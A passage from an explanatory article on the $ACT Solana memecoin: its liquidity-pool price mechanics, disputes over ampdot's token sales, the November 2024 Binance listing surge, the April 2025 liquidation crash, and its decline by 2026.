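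One sale could move the price this much because coins of this kind mostly trade through automated pools. A pool holds some of the token and some SOL, and the ratio between them sets the price. A seller adds tokens to the pool and takes SOL out, and the software keeps the product of the two amounts constant, apart from fees. If a single pool handled the whole sale, a 52% fall in price implies that the number of tokens in it rose by about 44%. The pool would have held about 77 million tokens and 14,100 SOL, worth $2.4 million, before the sale. The price would have been about 3 cents before the sale and 1.5 cents after it.

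ChainCatcher valued the developers' remaining 21 million tokens at $630,000, or 3 cents each, so it probably used the old price. At the new price, they were worth about half that.

The same estimate shows that a memecoin's market capitalisation can far exceed what its holders could cash out. Market capitalisation is a token's price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation, which for $ACT came to nearly $30 million at 3 cents a token. But the pool held only $2.4 million to pay holders who sold, and each sale lowered the price.

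It isn't clear who these developers were. Anyone who bought an eighth of the supply for 4 SOL must have bought almost at the start, which fits the people who launched the coin better than ampdot, who received tokens as a gift. But Nancy also counts ampdot among the "developers", so the word alone doesn't show who is meant.

### ampdot's tokens

An anonymous commenter on ampdot's Manifund page put the gift at 40 million tokens (4% of the supply) and linked to a tweet in which, the commenter said, ampdot acknowledged receiving it. Nancy wrote that ampdot had once held 6% of the supply, or about 60 million tokens, and the coin's website lists the same share. The two figures may refer to different dates, or one may be wrong.

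The commenter's first complaint was that ampdot had already sold more than $240,000 worth of $ACT and still held over $1 million worth. Holders had asked ampdot to release the tokens gradually on a fixed schedule instead of selling them. According to the commenter, ampdot had "shared and endorsed" the coin to collect funds, stopped talking to holders while selling, and then started talking to them again to prop up the price while continuing to sell. The price had by then dropped more than 80% from its high, and the commenter wanted the proceeds to go to the Manifund project rather than stay in ampdot's own wallet.

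In a later comment, the commenter alleged more specifically that ampdot had promised to pause sales, which raised the price, and had then sold more, for a total of over $1 million. They called this market manipulation and asked Manifund to close the appeal and refund its donors.

Austin Chen replied that Manifund's staff were not experts on crypto. As far as he could tell, ampdot had done nothing "outside the bounds of what is typical within the crypto ecosystem", and he saw no reason for Manifund to act. He suggested that anyone with concerns report them to the authorities, and said Manifund was not the place to complain about a token's price.

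The commenter denied caring about the price and asked for at least a note about the $1 million on the appeal, where ampdot still stated that they were receiving no other funding. The request was fair, because although ampdot had launched the appeal before the coin existed, the sentence stayed on the page afterwards. Chen's reply does not settle the main accusation, because breaking a promise to stop selling could be both typical of crypto and wrong. ampdot did not respond in the thread.

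Nancy accused ampdot of having "repeatedly deceived the community" and of quietly selling everything. The article quotes 0xWizard, who helped build the coin's Chinese-speaking community, as saying that people were angry about how ampdot sold, not about the sale itself. 0xWizard thought the final sale was good for $ACT because holders no longer had to worry about ampdot selling.

The coin's website describes ampdot as a co-founder who betrayed the project and left. According to Solana Compass, the site also claims that ampdot's sale gave holders "full ownership of the project" and brought in "over a million dollars in funding". Solana Compass looked for a public treasury wallet or a spending report and found neither. CoinDesk's price page and Kraken's *Crypto Asset Statement* (2025), a notice for Canadian customers, repeat the story of the departing co-founder. Kraken states that it took its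 information from third parties, so these versions are more likely to be copies of one account than separate confirmations.

ampdot gave their own version when Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, listed the coin in November. "I have never been comfortable with the ACT currency," they wrote, in the wording that Solana Compass takes from Decrypt, and they said that its backers had always used "my branding without my permission". (An English version of Nancy's article mistranslates this as ampdot having "never felt uncomfortable".) In the same statement, as Nancy reports it, ampdot said that they had given away, destroyed or sold all their tokens. They wanted no more listings on centralised exchanges, and offered to help the coin's community move to a new brand.

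According to Solana Compass, the Cyborgism wiki's page on Act I opens with the warning "if a crypto website sent you here, they're scamming you."

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. ampdot founded the Discord project but not the coin, a distinction that the term "co-founder" blurs. ampdot could also have accepted the tokens without ever agreeing to the use of the name. Still, holders who saw ampdot accept and acknowledge a large gift had some reason to think ampdot supported the coin. Whether ampdot broke a promise depends on the exact wording of tweets that neither Nancy nor the commenter quotes. The public blockchain can't resolve this because it only records who moved which tokens and when.

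ampdot sold far too early to maximize profit. Nancy calculated that ampdot's former 6% would have been worth more than $19 million on the day of the Binance listing, and the price rose much further that week. The timing doesn't answer the complaint about the pause, but it makes an elaborate plan to drive up the price and sell at the top seem unlikely.

Holders carried on without ampdot. 0xWizard told them that a decentralised research group of five or six other contributors would keep the project going. A community had already "claimed ownership" of $ACT on 19 October, the day the coin launched, according to DEX Screener, a site that tracks token prices. Just before the Binance listing, the coin had nearly 15,000 holders.

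### The Binance listing

On 11 November 2024, Binance announced that customers could buy and sell $ACT on its spot market from 10:00 UTC that day, as Ding (2024) reported in *Binance to List Act I*. Binance listed a second Solana memecoin, Peanut the Squirrel, at the same time. The exchange gave both tokens its Seed Tag, which marks newer tokens that may be especially volatile. To trade them, customers had to pass a quiz on the risks every 90 days.

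$ACT's market capitalisation rose from about $21 million to around $460 million in about ten hours. Much of the rise came before anyone could buy the coin on Binance, as traders elsewhere bought it expecting Binance's customers to follow. Nancy's headline describes $ACT as "about to be listed" and already up more than tenfold, and the article gives a high of $300 million.

Buyers had precedents to go on. The Daily Hodl's *Binance Triggers 2,224% Memecoin Eruption After Surprise Listing Announcement* (2024) cites a pseudonymous analyst who counted 15 memecoin listings on Binance that year and found that 80% of the coins rallied strongly afterwards. Nancy also mentions a large trader who moved about $3 million in SOL out of Binance to buy the two new coins. Ten days earlier, a $730,000 sale had halved the price of $ACT, so a purchase as large as this trader's could raise it sharply.

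News outlets reported very different rises, including 1,445%, 1,720% and 2,224%, mostly because the price was still climbing as they wrote. A rise from $21 million to $460 million is about 2,090%. Nancy's 1,445% matches the $300 million the coin had reached by the time of the article, and a 1,720% rise from the same starting point would put it at about $380 million. The Daily Hodl measured from the lowest price of the previous 24 hours, which gives a bigger percentage. But its two prices, $0.0191 and $0.486, give a rise of 2,444%, so its 2,224% is either a mistake or was calculated slightly earlier, when the price was about $0.44.

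The price peaked at about $0.95 that week, for a market capitalisation of more than $890 million.

### The crash of April 2025

By the following spring $ACT was trading at about $0.19. Binance customers could also bet on it through perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a token's price and have no expiry date. Traders can buy them largely with borrowed money.

A trader might put up $100, called margin, to hold a $1,000 position that gains if the price rises. If the price falls by nearly 10%, the margin is almost gone, and the exchange sells the position, which is called liquidation. Forced sales push the price down further, which can wipe out the next trader's margin.

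On 1 April 2025, shortly after 10:31 UTC, $ACT lost about half its value within half an hour. CoinDesk's *Some Crypto Tokens Plunge 50% Within Minutes on Binance* (2025) reports that exchanges liquidated a total of $6.28 million in bets on a price rise, about half of it from one trader. Several unrelated small coins fell at the same time, including DeXe by 30% and dForce by nearly 20%.

Binance published its explanation the same day in *Preliminary Investigation into Price Volatility of Low Market Cap Tokens* (2025). It said that three VIP customers had sold $ACT for about 514,000 USDT (a token designed to stay worth one dollar), and that a non-VIP customer had transferred in a large amount of $ACT and sold it for about 540,000 USDT. According to Binance, these sales set off liquidations and dragged down other small tokens. Binance reported finding no account that profited significantly from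 the crash, and said it could not restrict selling because the whole supply was already in circulation.

The four accounts sold just over $1 million worth between them, which was less than 1% of the coin's market capitalisation. (One of the sums is a thousand times too large in The Block's *Multiple altcoins suddenly crash on Binance, ACT loses 50% in minutes* (2025), where the VIP sales appear as 514 million USDT, several times what the whole coin was worth.)

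Critics blamed a change Binance had just made to its margin requirements for futures on $ACT and five other coins. The new requirements also applied to positions that traders already held. If a trader with $100 behind a $1,000 position suddenly needed $200, they would have to find another $100 or sell half the position, even if the price hadn't moved. CoinDesk thought that trading bots had probably adjusted their positions in response, and that the disruption had spread from futures to the spot market.

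Benson Sun, a former community manager at the collapsed exchange FTX, complained that traders had less than three hours to react. In CoinGape's *Binance Update Sparks 50% Decline For Solana Meme Coin ACT*, he argues that Binance should first have worked out how many positions the change would close and warned any market makers (firms that constantly offer to buy and sell a coin) that held large ones. CoinDesk reports that the announcement came at 10:30 UTC, only a minute before the fall began. Sun's three hours would make sense if the notice went out earlier that morning and the rules took effect at 10:30.

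Binance maintained that it had reduced the permitted borrowing as a precaution and that there were "no market anomalies during the adjustments". The Block countered the critics by noting that the five other coins under the new rules did not fall nearly as sharply. That would fit some observers' theory that the rule change might have squeezed one market maker with a large position in $ACT, whose software then sold unrelated coins to limit its losses. The Block also reported a pseudonymous analyst's claim that the market maker Wintermute had sold a massive amount of $ACT that day. CoinDesk could not confirm a related rumour of a misconfigured bot.

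Binance's explanation and the critics' could both be right. Binance identified which accounts sold but did not say why, and a sudden demand for more margin would give traders a good reason to sell. After the crash, the coin's market capitalisation was about $95 million.

### The coin in 2026

On 13 January 2026, according to Solana Compass, Binance stopped trading $ACT against FDUSD, another token tied to the dollar, and dropped 19 other trading pairs with it. On 18 June it gave $ACT its Monitoring Tag, which marks coins that Binance considers riskier than its other listings and watches more closely. Bitcoinist's *Binance Adds ACT, BLUR, PIVX And QKC To Monitoring Tag List* stresses that the tag is not a notice of removal, though Binance can remove a coin that stops meeting its standards. Those standards include trading activity and development progress. The second is a problem for $ACT because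 it has no product to develop.

Miller noted in *Binance Flags New Tokens as High Risk* (2026) that Binance had flagged nine other tokens less than a month earlier, so the tag was not aimed at $ACT in particular. Miller described $ACT as "an AI protocol token", which shows how closely it had become associated with the Discord project. In its 2025 notice, Kraken similarly called $ACT an open-source protocol for interacting AI agents, but a few lines later called it a memecoin with "no intrinsic utility" beyond signalling membership of a community and supporting grassroots AI projects.

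The price was about $0.009 in May 2026 and $0.0088 in November, roughly 99% below its peak. Even someone who bought at the lowest price of the day before the Binance listing and held on would have lost more than half their money. With about 948 million tokens in circulation, the market capitalisation was $8.34 million. Kraken lists the maximum supply as a billion, so holders have presumably destroyed the other roughly 52 million, some of which may have been ampdot's.

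$ACT still trades on Binance, OKX and Kraken, with about $4 million traded in a day. Its community Twitter account has gone quiet. Solana Compass found that from mid-August 2026 the account only reposted one developer's AI tools, and that its last post, on 30 August, was not about the coin either.
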